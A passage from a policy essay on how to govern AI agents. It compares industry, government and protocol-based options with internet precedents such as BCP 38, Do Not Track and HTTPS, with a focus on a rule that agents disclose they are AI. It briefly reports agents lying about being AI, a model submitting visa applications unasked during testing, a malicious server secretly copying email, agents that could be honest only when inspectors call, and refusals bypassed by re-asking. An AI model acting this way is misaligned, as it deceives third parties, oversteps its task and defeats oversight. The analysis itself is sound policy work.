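The US government is working with these company-led projects. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops voluntary standards, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its stated aims include encouraging people to adopt agents they can trust and cementing American dominance in the technology. So far it has supported a paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions, and a request for public comments on their security. Bucknall and colleagues welcome NIST's engagement with industry protocols, and warn that governments which insist on traditional procedures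 risk being overtaken. NIST's work on identity could help a restaurant identify whose agent is calling, but it does not cover how the agent should behave.

### Proposals for an American-led body

On 17 June 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined a working session of G7 leaders in Evian, France, which the G7 Research Group describes as a first. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked the leaders for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. He published a fuller plan in July.

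Demis Hassabis modeled his proposed AI watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first volunteer their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests revealed major risks, the watchdog could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis wanted the watchdog running within months, ideally before the end of the year.

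FINRA is a promising model for a rulebook on agents because it regulates conduct. It can fine brokers who lie to clients or bar them from the industry. But American law requires firms that deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules. Hassabis's proposed body would start without compulsory membership, and it would first test models for dangerous abilities rather than handle complaints about agents from businesses such as restaurants.

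The plan won support from people who rarely agree. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who usually opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. By mid-September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

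Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of using safety as cover for a "cartel". Gomez competes with them, so he has his own reasons to object, but a body funded by the largest companies could easily write tests that suit its funders. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* also found it unclear why companies outside the United States would submit to American approval. China has called for an organisation open to every country.

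Altman had made a separate proposal in the Financial Times at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his plan for a US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. The forum would set standards, assess risks and offer advanced AI to the countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". Chesterman and Hall thought this was better than leaving every country to improvise, but they objected that Altman had left out the UN and argued that companies should not set the terms.

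Access to the best models could be a strong incentive, as access to American airports was for Mexico. But the United States has shown that it can withhold the models. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models. A government that joined Altman's forum might therefore wonder whether obeying the rules would guarantee its access.

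SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft, but outsiders see little of what happens in the data centres where companies train models. That is a serious problem for rules about dangerous research. It matters less for the disclosure rule, because a regulator could phone an agent and ask whether it is an AI.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept the companies' offer with two changes: governments and civil society would have to help write the standards, and companies would have to obey them. It warns that the companies would probably prefer purely technical standards, which would look like accountability without providing much.

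The best precedent for the Brookings proposal is the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that the G7 set up in 1989. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, which shows that a small group of rich countries can write rules of conduct that spread across most of the world. A rulebook for agents would need a penalty as effective as the task force's public lists, and Brookings does not specify one. Its examples also concern how AI companies treat competitors and the developers who build on their models, so somebody would have to extend the idea to tenants and suppliers.

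OpenAI presents American state laws as another starting point. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that laws on the safety of the most powerful models in California, New York and Illinois are helping to create a national baseline, which could lay the groundwork for a US-led global framework.

### The White House Accord

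Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) have already signed a joint agreement with the US government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

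The Accord set no dates, so on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

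Companies face no legal penalty for missing these dates, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company will hire its own auditor, who may hesitate to criticise a client. Companies also made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and the public evidence that they kept them is patchy.

The controls also address a different problem from the lie about the soda. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should stop models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". A company whose agent regularly deceived suppliers could still pass its audit if the agent never broke into a computer.

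Still, this small group has reacted quickly to an agent's conduct. An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman, and the incident prompted the task force's first "action". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported this on 13 October, two weeks after the companies signed the Accord. ICANN, by comparison, took almost five years to require reminder emails. But the visa applications had gone to the US government, which could complain directly to the task force in a way that a restaurant in London could not.

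### Whether AI needs a body at all

Milton Mueller, who laughed at calls for global AI governance in 2024, thinks all these proposals misunderstand what AI is. He argues that "AI" is a loose name for distributed computing, meaning the chips, networks, data and software that many people own and combine for different purposes. A body that governed AI would therefore need power over all of it. Mueller would rather deal with particular harms through the laws and institutions that already cover them.

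Existing law can deal with some of the harms that agents cause. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay, and argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to compensate him under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. A North Carolina court might likewise decide Mack's case without a special rule about AI.

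Moffatt's claim was much easier to pursue because he and Air Canada were in the same country. A supplier in Leeds who loses £50 to an agent run from Brazil may have a good case in English law but no practical way to pursue it. Mueller's side can answer that the same is true when a human scammer phones from Brazil, and governments have never created a world body to deal with telephone fraud.

Agents make the old problem bigger because one operator can run thousands of calls at once, each causing a loss too small to sue over. That may justify closer cooperation between existing regulators before it justifies a new organisation. Mueller's argument is weaker on the disclosure rule. A restaurant owner may want to know whether he is talking to a machine even if nobody cheats him, and he may have no legal right to an answer. A national parliament could give him that right, but the law would be hard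 to enforce against callers abroad.

### The disclosure rule as a company commitment

If the six companies wanted to add the disclosure rule to the Accord, their staff could draft it in weeks and the companies could adopt it with six signatures. Any one company could refuse, and the others might then hesitate for fear of losing customers who prefer an agent that dodges the question. Adopting the rule together would remove that fear, although competition authorities might investigate rivals for agreeing on how their products deal with suppliers.

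The companies that build models would train them to say truthfully that they were AI agents. This would work by telephone and email, so it would reach agents that had no .agent name and calls that carried no marker. It would not work every time, as the lies in Andon Labs' simulation suggest. Training also could not enable a model to say who is answerable for the agent built on it, so the developer would have to make business customers provide a name and check that it wasn't a shell company's.

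If the bot that phoned Dave Strauss had denied being a bot, its developer could have cut off the operator's access to the model. That would have stopped the calls, whereas suspending a domain name would not have. But the rule entitles Strauss only to the name of someone answerable for the agent, and he would have needed to know which developer to complain to. The developer would then have had to punish a paying customer based only on a stranger's complaint. An operator that lost access could switch to a company outside the Accord, or download a model and run it on its own computers.

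The Agentic AI Foundation could add a standard field naming the company responsible for each agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had a working group on agents since August 2026. Its *Agents Charter* lists two members, from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, and limits the group to making agent systems work together. The core maintainers can widen that scope, so a few people could approve the field. The field would not help Strauss, because the bot spoke to him and did not use him as a tool.

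Once restaurants have their own agents, the companies would be best placed to amend the rule. Several companies that build the models also help run the foundation that holds A2A, so they could retrain the agents and change the message format at about the same time. They could drop the rule just as easily if they were losing customers because of it, and Strauss could not vote on that decision or appeal it.

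## Do rules of conduct spread the way technical standards do?

OpenAI adopted MCP, a rival's protocol, within four months, though nobody ordered it to. People who want engineers or companies to write the rules for AI agents hope that a good rule of conduct would spread in a similar way. Supporters of ICANN's contracts and ICAO's treaty doubt it, and would rather give somebody the power to require compliance. Two worked examples show why they might be right.

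### 100 agents and a protocol

In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, each with its own principal, adopting a new protocol costs a principal 1 and brings in 0.02 for every other agent that uses it. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If 10 agents use the protocol, the next principal would pay 1 to gain 0.2, so it is better off waiting. At 50 users, the cost equals the gain. Above 50, every remaining principal gains by joining, and each one that joins increases the gain for the rest. When all 100 agents use the protocol, each principal has paid 1 and gains 1.98.

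Economists call this a network effect. It lets a popular standard work without enforcement, because other agents can't understand an agent that departs from the format, and that agent's own principal suffers most. Getting the first 50 users is harder. Somebody usually has to pay them, order them to join or convince them that others will follow. The US Department of Defense paid for the development of TCP/IP and required its own network to switch to it.

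Network effects can also hold back a better standard when people already use a worse one, so even technical standards don't always spread unaided. The IETF standardised IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system, in 1998. Bucknall and colleagues report that it still serves only about half of internet users, because it doesn't work with the old system and this imposed heavy costs on the networks that switched first. DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that a domain name's address is genuine, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%.

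### 100 agents and a rule against lying

Suppose the same 100 agents have a rule against lying. A principal whose agent obeys it loses 1, because honest agents get slightly worse deals. Each agent that lies does 3 of harm, spread evenly across the other 99 principals, so each of them loses about 0.03. The table shows what one principal loses.

| What the other 99 agents do | Loss if its agent obeys | Loss if its agent lies |
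|---|---|---|
| All obey | 1 | 0 |
| All lie | 4 | 3 |

Lying saves the principal 1 in both rows, and in every case between them, because its agent's lies hurt only other people. If every principal reasons this way, all of them lie and each loses 3, instead of the 1 each would have lost if all had obeyed. The protocol had a tipping point at 50 users, but this rule has none, because even when 99 agents are honest, the hundredth agent's principal still saves 1 if its agent lies.

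Principals who deal with each other repeatedly can escape this trap if they can tell who lied, because they can refuse to deal with the liar again. Radio interference is easier to prevent because it usually hurts the offender too. These deterrents are much weaker for an agent that phones a stranger once.

The principals in this example would at least welcome someone who enforced the rule, because enforcement would save each of them 2. But suppose all the harm falls on tenants and restaurant owners who have no agents and answer their own phones. If all 100 agents lie, their principals save 100 in total and the third parties lose 300. The principals then have no selfish reason to want the rule, even if everyone else would obey it. With these numbers, an enforced rule leaves them better off only if more than a third of the harm falls on them. A body run by people who deploy agents might therefore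 agree to protect principals from one another's agents but not to protect third parties such as Dave Strauss.

### Forged addresses

Internet providers have faced a choice like this since 2000. Every packet of data carries its sender's address, which the sender can forge. An attacker can send requests to thousands of servers using a victim's address, so that the servers' replies flood the victim's network.

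Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, urged all providers to check the packets coming from their customers and drop any with a source address outside the customer's range. The IETF published their text as a "Best Current Practice", known as BCP 38. It is close to a rule of conduct, because networks can connect without following it. A provider that filters pays for the work but mainly protects other people's networks, and it can still receive forged packets from everyone else. Ferguson and Senie did note that filtering helps the provider by making the source of an attack easier to find.

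The Spoofer project, now run by the research group CAIDA, has tested since 2005 whether networks block forged packets. Volunteers install a program that tries to send such packets from their own connection. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, by Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, compared the results over time, leaving out volunteers whose routers rewrite addresses and so can hide a provider's failure to filter. The share of tested networks that let forged packets out rose from 20.4 per cent in May 2006 to 30.5 per cent in the year to August 2019, while the share of address blocks that did so fell from 18.3 to 14.9 per cent. The paper concluded that filtering had not generally improved. In November 2026, CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* showed that 202 of 777 tested networks, or 26 per cent, let at least some forged packets out.

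Volunteers are not a random sample. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, added remote scans to the volunteers' tests and found that only 11 per cent of the measured networks consistently filtered outgoing packets. The true share is probably higher, because at least one of the scanning methods can detect only networks that fail to filter.

These are poor results for a 26-year-old rule, but they are better than we would expect from the example of the lying agents. About three-quarters of the networks in CAIDA's sample blocked every forgery, although the incentives seem to favour doing nothing. Comcast and AT&T, which run some of the largest networks, filter throughout their networks. CircleID (2014) published an argument that operators have more incentive to filter than critics assume, because bandwidth costs money and filters were getting easier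 to install. But if filtering paid for itself, more of the remaining networks would probably have adopted it in the 12 years since.

Incentives also can't be the whole explanation. Providers can protect themselves by filtering incoming packets whose source addresses are forged to look like they come from inside the provider's own network. Luckie and colleagues found that this is even less common, and that about two-thirds of networks failed to do it in at least one place. Some operators lack the time or knowledge, and others wrongly think they have switched filtering on everywhere. Luckie and colleagues argue that the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for manufacturers to sell equipment with filtering already on. AI developers could do something similar by training models to disclose by default, so that getting them to lie would take an operator extra effort.

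Encouragement has achieved little. In 2014, the Internet Society began a campaign that asks networks to commit publicly to good practice, including filtering. In the 2019 data, networks that had joined were no more likely than others to filter. The researchers also sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test. When they stopped, networks went on fixing the problem at the same rate, which suggests that the emails made no difference. In 2012, the US communications regulator convened a multistakeholder group to write voluntary guidelines against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The regulator then asked internet providers to say publicly whether they would comply, and the providers refused to say.

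Three-quarters compliance would do more good for the disclosure rule than it does for BCP 38. *Initial Longitudinal Analysis of IP Source Spoofing Capability on the Internet* (Beverly, Koga and claffy, 2013) explained that an attacker doesn't need many unfiltered networks to do damage. A restaurant, by contrast, benefits from each agent that tells the truth. Suppose it gets 100 calls from agents and 100 from people, and asks every caller whether they are an agent. If 74 agents admit it and 26 deny it, about one in five denials comes from an agent. If all 100 agents denied it, half the denials would. However, the agents that lie also benefit from the others' honesty, because the owner has more reason to believe a denial.

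### A signal that websites ignored

Do Not Track separated the format from the rules of conduct more clearly. When a user ticked a box in her browser, it sent each website a signal that she did not want companies following her from site to site. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, set up a working group in 2011 to define the system. The group wrote two documents, one on the signal and the other on what websites and advertisers should do when they received it. Advertising networks, for example, were not to link a user's activity across sites, with exceptions for purposes such as billing and security.

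By June 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). Seven months later the working group closed, and W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) explained that too few companies had adopted the practices it described. Browser makers could add a setting cheaply and offer it to users as a benefit, but websites and advertisers would have had to give up data that earned them money. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the document on the signal, acknowledged that some recipients might not comply with a user's preference.

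The abandoned rules had their own disclosure duty. A company that ignored the signal had to tell the user's browser and give its reasons in its privacy policy. Companies could have kept tracking users as long as they disclosed it, but too few signed up even so. University of Oxford (2020) pointed out that the signal could also help trackers, because an unusual browser setting makes a particular user easier to recognise. It added that Apple removed Do Not Track from its Safari browser the month after the W3C gave up.

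Developers could similarly build a standard message for asking "are you an AI agent?" into their software, only for dishonest operators to ignore it. California later gave legal force to a similar privacy signal, Global Privacy Control. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims, including one that it had ignored the signal.

### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

Crawlers are programs that copy web pages for search engines and other uses. A website's robots.txt file lists pages that its owner does not want crawlers to fetch. The convention dates from 1994, and the IETF made it a formal standard in 2022. The file cannot stop a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator respects it.

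Search engines had good reasons to skip pages when website owners asked them to. They needed the owners' goodwill and lost little by leaving out a few pages, and most owners wanted to appear in search results. A company collecting text to train an AI model has less to offer owners, because the model may answer people's questions without sending them to the website. The company also loses useful material if it complies. A voluntary rule that works well in one industry can therefore work badly in another.

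The IETF's AIPREF working group, formed in January 2025, planned a simple vocabulary for website owners to state their preferences about AI in robots.txt or in the headers sent with a web page. Open Future, which had written the original proposal, reported in *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) that a two-day meeting in July had reached reasonable agreement, with two issues unresolved. This assessment proved too hopeful. In September the chairs issued a last call on the drafts, and they wrote in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) that the response was not what they had expected. The IETF's summary of the next meeting described the group as "back to square one".

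The chairs then cut the most contentious terms and moved the deadline to August 2026. Keller and Thomson still warned in *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), published that month, that no part of the draft had the group's consensus. One dispute in March had been over whether "fine-tuning" (training an existing model further for a narrower purpose) belonged in the same category as building a new model. A broader category would let a publisher object to more uses with a single statement.

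AIPREF's participants have argued over definitions for a long time, which suggests they expect the words to matter, perhaps in courts or contracts, even though the IETF won't enforce them. A working group on the disclosure rule would have to define "AI agent" and "answerable", and could easily get stuck in the same way.

### How encryption spread

Web encryption did spread, although it too mostly protected people other than those who paid for it. The original web protocol, HTTP, sent everything unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read or alter it. The IETF had standardised a secure version, HTTPS, by 2000. Website owners had to buy a certificate and complete a difficult installation, mainly to protect their visitors. For years, HTTPS was used mostly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, half of the most popular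 websites still used unencrypted connections by default in 2017, and most smaller sites did not offer encryption at all.

HTTPS became widespread only after the incentives for website owners changed. The service Let's Encrypt made certificates free and much easier to install. Browsers began warning people who visited unencrypted sites, so owners had reason to worry about losing visitors. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. In the example of the 100 agents, free certificates lower the cost of obeying from 1 to nearly 0, and browser warnings add a penalty for disobeying. These changes came within a few years of one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

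For AI agents, the equivalent of Let's Encrypt would be a free tool that added a signed disclosure to every message. The equivalent of the browser warning would be restaurant booking software that flagged any caller without one. The comparison is imperfect because that software cannot check whether a caller who claims to be human really is, while a browser can instantly check whether a connection is encrypted.

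HTTPS also shows how hard it is to add protection late, and MCP is already running into this problem. In one study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6 per cent of the tested MCP servers had flaws in how outside software registered for access. A new version of MCP in November 2025 switched to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would keep working. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software could run commands on a user's computer without checking them. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP and that developers who build on it must add their own safeguards. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting until its developer updated it. A required field naming the company responsible for an agent would likewise be much easier to add now than after another hundred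 thousand tools exist.

### What running code can test

Engineers can test a protocol by running it, and the result doesn't depend on anybody's values. Two teams write software from the same document and connect their machines. If the messages don't get through, something is wrong with the document or the software.

Such a test reveals little about conduct. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server that handled email and "built trust over 15 versions" before its developer added code that secretly copied users' messages to an outside computer. The emails still reached their intended recipients, so the server would have passed a test of whether the protocol worked. Chris McElroy, a marketing consultant who took part in early arguments over ICANN, argues more broadly in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* that the IETF's slogan about rough consensus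 and running code put functionality before fairness. He doubts that this can work for AI, where running code may do immediate harm.

McElroy's doubt applies more to some rules than to others. A researcher could easily test whether agents obey the disclosure rule by phoning the same booking agent a thousand times, asking in many different ways whether it is an AI, and counting the false answers. She could also test some claims about whether the rule is a good one. If an operator objects that restaurants will hang up on agents that say they are AIs, she can measure how often they do. She could not determine by experiment how many lost bookings are worth accepting so that restaurant owners know they are talking to an AI. But a working group could use data to settle a good part of its argument before reaching that question.

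BCP 38 is testable but has not become universal, and people can also prepare for a test. Among networks in the Internet Society's campaign, Luckie and colleagues found that 11.1 per cent allowed forgery in tests the networks had probably run on themselves, compared with 25.0 per cent in tests that visitors had more likely run. *Martians Among Us* (2025) identified networks that had passed on packets with invalid source addresses, and found that about 63 per cent of them appeared in the Spoofer data as blocking forgeries. An operator of AI agents could similarly tell them to be honest on any call involving an inspector's phone number.

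### When honesty pays

The disclosure rule would spread more easily if it benefited the principals who followed it. A hotel chain with a good reputation might want restaurants to know that its agent was calling, because they would trust it to pay. Restaurants could strengthen that motive by using software that turns away unidentified agents. Suppose a principal still loses 1 unit by disclosing, but gains 0.02 for each restaurant that does this. Principals would then gain overall from disclosing once more than 50 restaurants did so, which gives the rule a tipping point like a protocol's.

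This depends on two conditions that often aren't met. The restaurant must be able to verify the disclosure, which it can't do just by listening to a voice, and it must be free to refuse. Strauss could hang up on a bot, but Laura Mack could hardly stop dealing with her landlord.

An experiment could test whether disclosure puts principals at a disadvantage. Researchers could have agents make several thousand similar restaurant booking requests, with half of the agents, chosen at random, saying that they are AI. If those agents got as many tables as the others, operators would have little reason to avoid disclosure, and a voluntary rule might be enough. If they got far fewer, operators would probably need outside pressure to follow the rule, at least until restaurants began to reward disclosure.

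A yearly survey could show whether the rule was spreading. People with ordinary phone numbers would ask a random sample of agents what they were and who was answerable for them. The survey should compare countries with and without disclosure laws, since a rise in honest answers might otherwise only reflect the law. It should also cover agents built on downloaded models, whose developers can't cut off a dishonest operator. If the share of honest answers climbed well above nine in ten where no law required it, that would be good evidence for voluntary rules. If it stalled at around three-quarters, as filtering has in CAIDA's sample, someone would have to pressure the remaining operators to comply.

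## Who could make every agent follow the rules?

An operator whose agent ignores the disclosure rule has little reason to change unless somebody can withhold something the operator needs. ICANN has that power over registrars because there is only one root zone, and states have it over airlines because aircraft have to land somewhere. An AI agent needs a model, a computer to run it on and a way of reaching people. Many agents will also need to pay for things or prove whom they belong to. Different companies supply these services, and each could refuse to serve an agent that breaks the rule.

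### Model developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models on servers they control, and operators use them over the internet. So when a developer retrains its model or closes an operator's account, the change takes effect in every country.

Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run a copy and alter it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. A downloaded model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but users can often undo that easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again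 a few times. Training that makes a model admit it is an AI would probably be no harder to undo.

These open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

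Suppose the six companies that signed the White House Accord adopted the disclosure rule and nobody else did. An operator that disliked the rule could switch to Kimi, or to Ergo, since Amazon is not one of the six, and use a model three to six months out of date. That model would be almost as good for booking tables. In 2018 Google demonstrated a program that phoned restaurants, and the models anyone can download today are far more capable. The operator might also save money. AISI put the cost of one long hacking test at roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

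A lead of a few months is much more useful when the worry is a dangerous new ability. AISI treats it as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The lead gives no such time to prepare in the case of the disclosure rule, because an agent doesn't need the newest model to pass as human on the phone.

Governments have also concentrated on the leading developers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act places its most demanding duties to prevent misuse on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews left out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

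Even if a rulebook required Moonshot and Amazon to publish models that disclose by default, operators who wanted to deceive people would change the setting.

### Cloud companies and chip makers

Most operators of open models don't own computers that can run the largest ones. Even Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other companies host the model, and a host can refuse a customer just as a developer can.

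Epoch AI calculates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they all enforced the disclosure rule, they would reach many agents that the model developers cannot. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and that cloud companies cannot control computers their customers own. Small models are also improving quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best AI systems.

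Cloud companies already have many of the tools for enforcing rules on AI agents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models once they are running, and found that fifteen rest on technology that commercial providers use today. Those tools work if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not especially skilled. Ansari judged none of them adequate against a state with advanced capabilities, so they would not stop an intelligence service whose agent posed as a human.

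If the host enforced the rules, its customers would also lose some privacy, because the host would have to scan their conversations to catch an agent denying that it is an AI.

Chip makers could in theory go further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that would block forbidden operations, such as training runs above a set size, and warns that whoever set the rules could easily exert great power over how people used the chips. A chip can count calculations, but it has no obvious way to detect that "I'm Anna, I work for Mr Jones" is a lie. American politicians are also wary of building such controls into chips. The proposed Chip Security Act would have companies verify where advanced chips are, but CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, stresses that the bill does not require a kill switch.

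### Agent identity systems

Several groups want to give agents an identity that strangers can check. The best-known proposal is DNSid. Naveed Ihsanullah of Identity Digital, a company that runs domain name registries, is the sole author of the draft that reached the IETF in June 2026. He is the engineer who asked in Vienna whether anyone was addressing agents' lack of a "durable owner". Vint Cerf's name is often attached to DNSid, though he did not write it. Domain Name Wire (2026) reported in July that he had joined the project's advisory board.

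*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) proposes identifying AI agents through the existing domain name system. Suppose a company called Acme names its booking agent booking.acme.com. Acme publishes a signed record under that name, which identifies acme.com as answerable for the agent and links to the keys that prove a message came from it. A separate log that nobody can alter undetected shows when Acme created the agent, changed its keys or retired it. Months after Acme shut the agent down, an auditor could still establish who was responsible for a financial report it had signed.

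The draft deliberately does not regulate conduct. It does not monitor what an agent does or judge whether Acme is trustworthy, and both Acme and the people its agent contacts can ignore the system. It also names a domain, whose owner may be hard to identify without help from the registrar or a court. That would protect the woman hiding from her ex-husband, but Dave Strauss might still not know whom to complain to.

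Companies that sell domain names have a commercial interest in how agents are identified. Ihsanullah recommends a separate domain for each agent as the strongest form of the scheme, which would require many new domains. GoDaddy contributed to another system, the Agent Name Service, and GoDaddy's chief strategy officer argues for it in Sine (2026), *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. Cerf expects the standard that works best to win, as he believes TCP/IP did, according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*. But TCP/IP had a sponsor, the US Department of Defense, that could order a switch to it, and no agent identity system has a sponsor with that power.

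In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that an agent's internet phone calls could carry the identity of the person controlling it, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, as internet providers do with customers' details in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues expect online platforms to drive adoption, because customers are more willing to deal with an agent if they know that a real person is responsible for it.

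Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, want these separate efforts to fit together. They argue that standards for identity, permissions and communication between agents are becoming an "authority layer" for the internet. This layer would record who authorised an agent, what it may do and for how long, and let that person withdraw that authority. They worry that when an action passes through a chain of agents and platforms, nobody may be accountable for it, even if a technical record shows who did what.

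Laura Mack's case shows why they are right to worry. She knew who was answerable for the emails about her rent, and by her account the complex evicted her anyway. A perfect identity system would have given her better evidence for court but not kept her in her home. Reyzelman (2026) similarly argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing who a visitor is isn't enough for a website to decide whether to let them in.

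Knowing who is answerable still matters, as Dyson argued, if somebody can punish that person. Number plates don't slow cars down by themselves, but without them speed cameras couldn't be used to fine anyone.

Chan and colleagues also consider certificates that vouch for an agent's behaviour, such as how it handles private information. They are cautious because of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make. Companies that people would otherwise distrust have the most reason to seek a seal of approval, and Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that the sites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't.

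### Payment networks

An agent that buys things has to pay for them, and Visa and Mastercard handle a large share of card payments outside China. Their rules apply to shops worldwide through contracts with banks. The banks have usually checked their customers' identities, so a card payment can be traced to someone even if the agent runs on a downloaded model.

The card networks have used this power before in response to a company's conduct. In December 2020 they stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports that it hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Within days the site removed millions of videos posted by users it had not verified.

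Card networks would miss most of the agents that have caused trouble for third parties so far. Booking a table is often free, and the landlord's assistant in Mack's case was asking for money, not spending it. Agents can also pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. When an agent does pay by card, the network sees an amount and a recipient, so it would learn that the agent had lied to a supplier only if someone complained.

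### Websites and phone companies

Websites and phone companies can refuse an agent, as Resy does, whatever model it runs on and whoever owns the computer. But they can't easily tell which visitors are agents. Chan and colleagues describe CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, as unreliable. They suggest that websites open a separate channel for agents and make it faster or less restricted than the one for people, so that operators choose it. Websites could then require identification there. But an agent that gained more by passing as human would stay in the ordinary channel.

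For Strauss, the phone network is the nearest thing to an airport, because every call has to come through it. In the United States, phone companies already may not accept calls directly from a provider that is missing from a federal database of companies with plans to prevent illegal robocalls. The rule also applies to foreign providers that use American numbers. In August 2025, the Federal Communications Commission removed more than 1,200 providers from the database at once. A similar rule could cut off providers that repeatedly carried calls from undisclosed agents.

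It would not catch everything. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received more than 50 billion robocalls in 2024, three years after the database rule took effect, although that figure includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders. The phone company can act on nearly every call but doesn't hear what is said. A developer or host can examine the conversation, but only for agents on its own servers. Enforcing the disclosure rule would probably take both companies, with a complaint from someone like Strauss to connect the two.

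### How browser makers police certificates

Private companies already enforce common rules across the whole web, through the certificates behind HTTPS. When you visit your bank's website, your browser needs proof that it has reached the real one. The site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that is supposed to have checked that whoever requested it controls the domain. A careless authority could give a criminal a certificate for your bank's address.

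Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on minimum rules for these checks in an association called the CA/Browser Forum. The forum cannot fine anyone, but Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which authorities their software trusts. If a browser stops trusting an authority, the browser's users see a warning that the connection is not safe when they visit the websites of that authority's customers, and those customers soon leave the authority.

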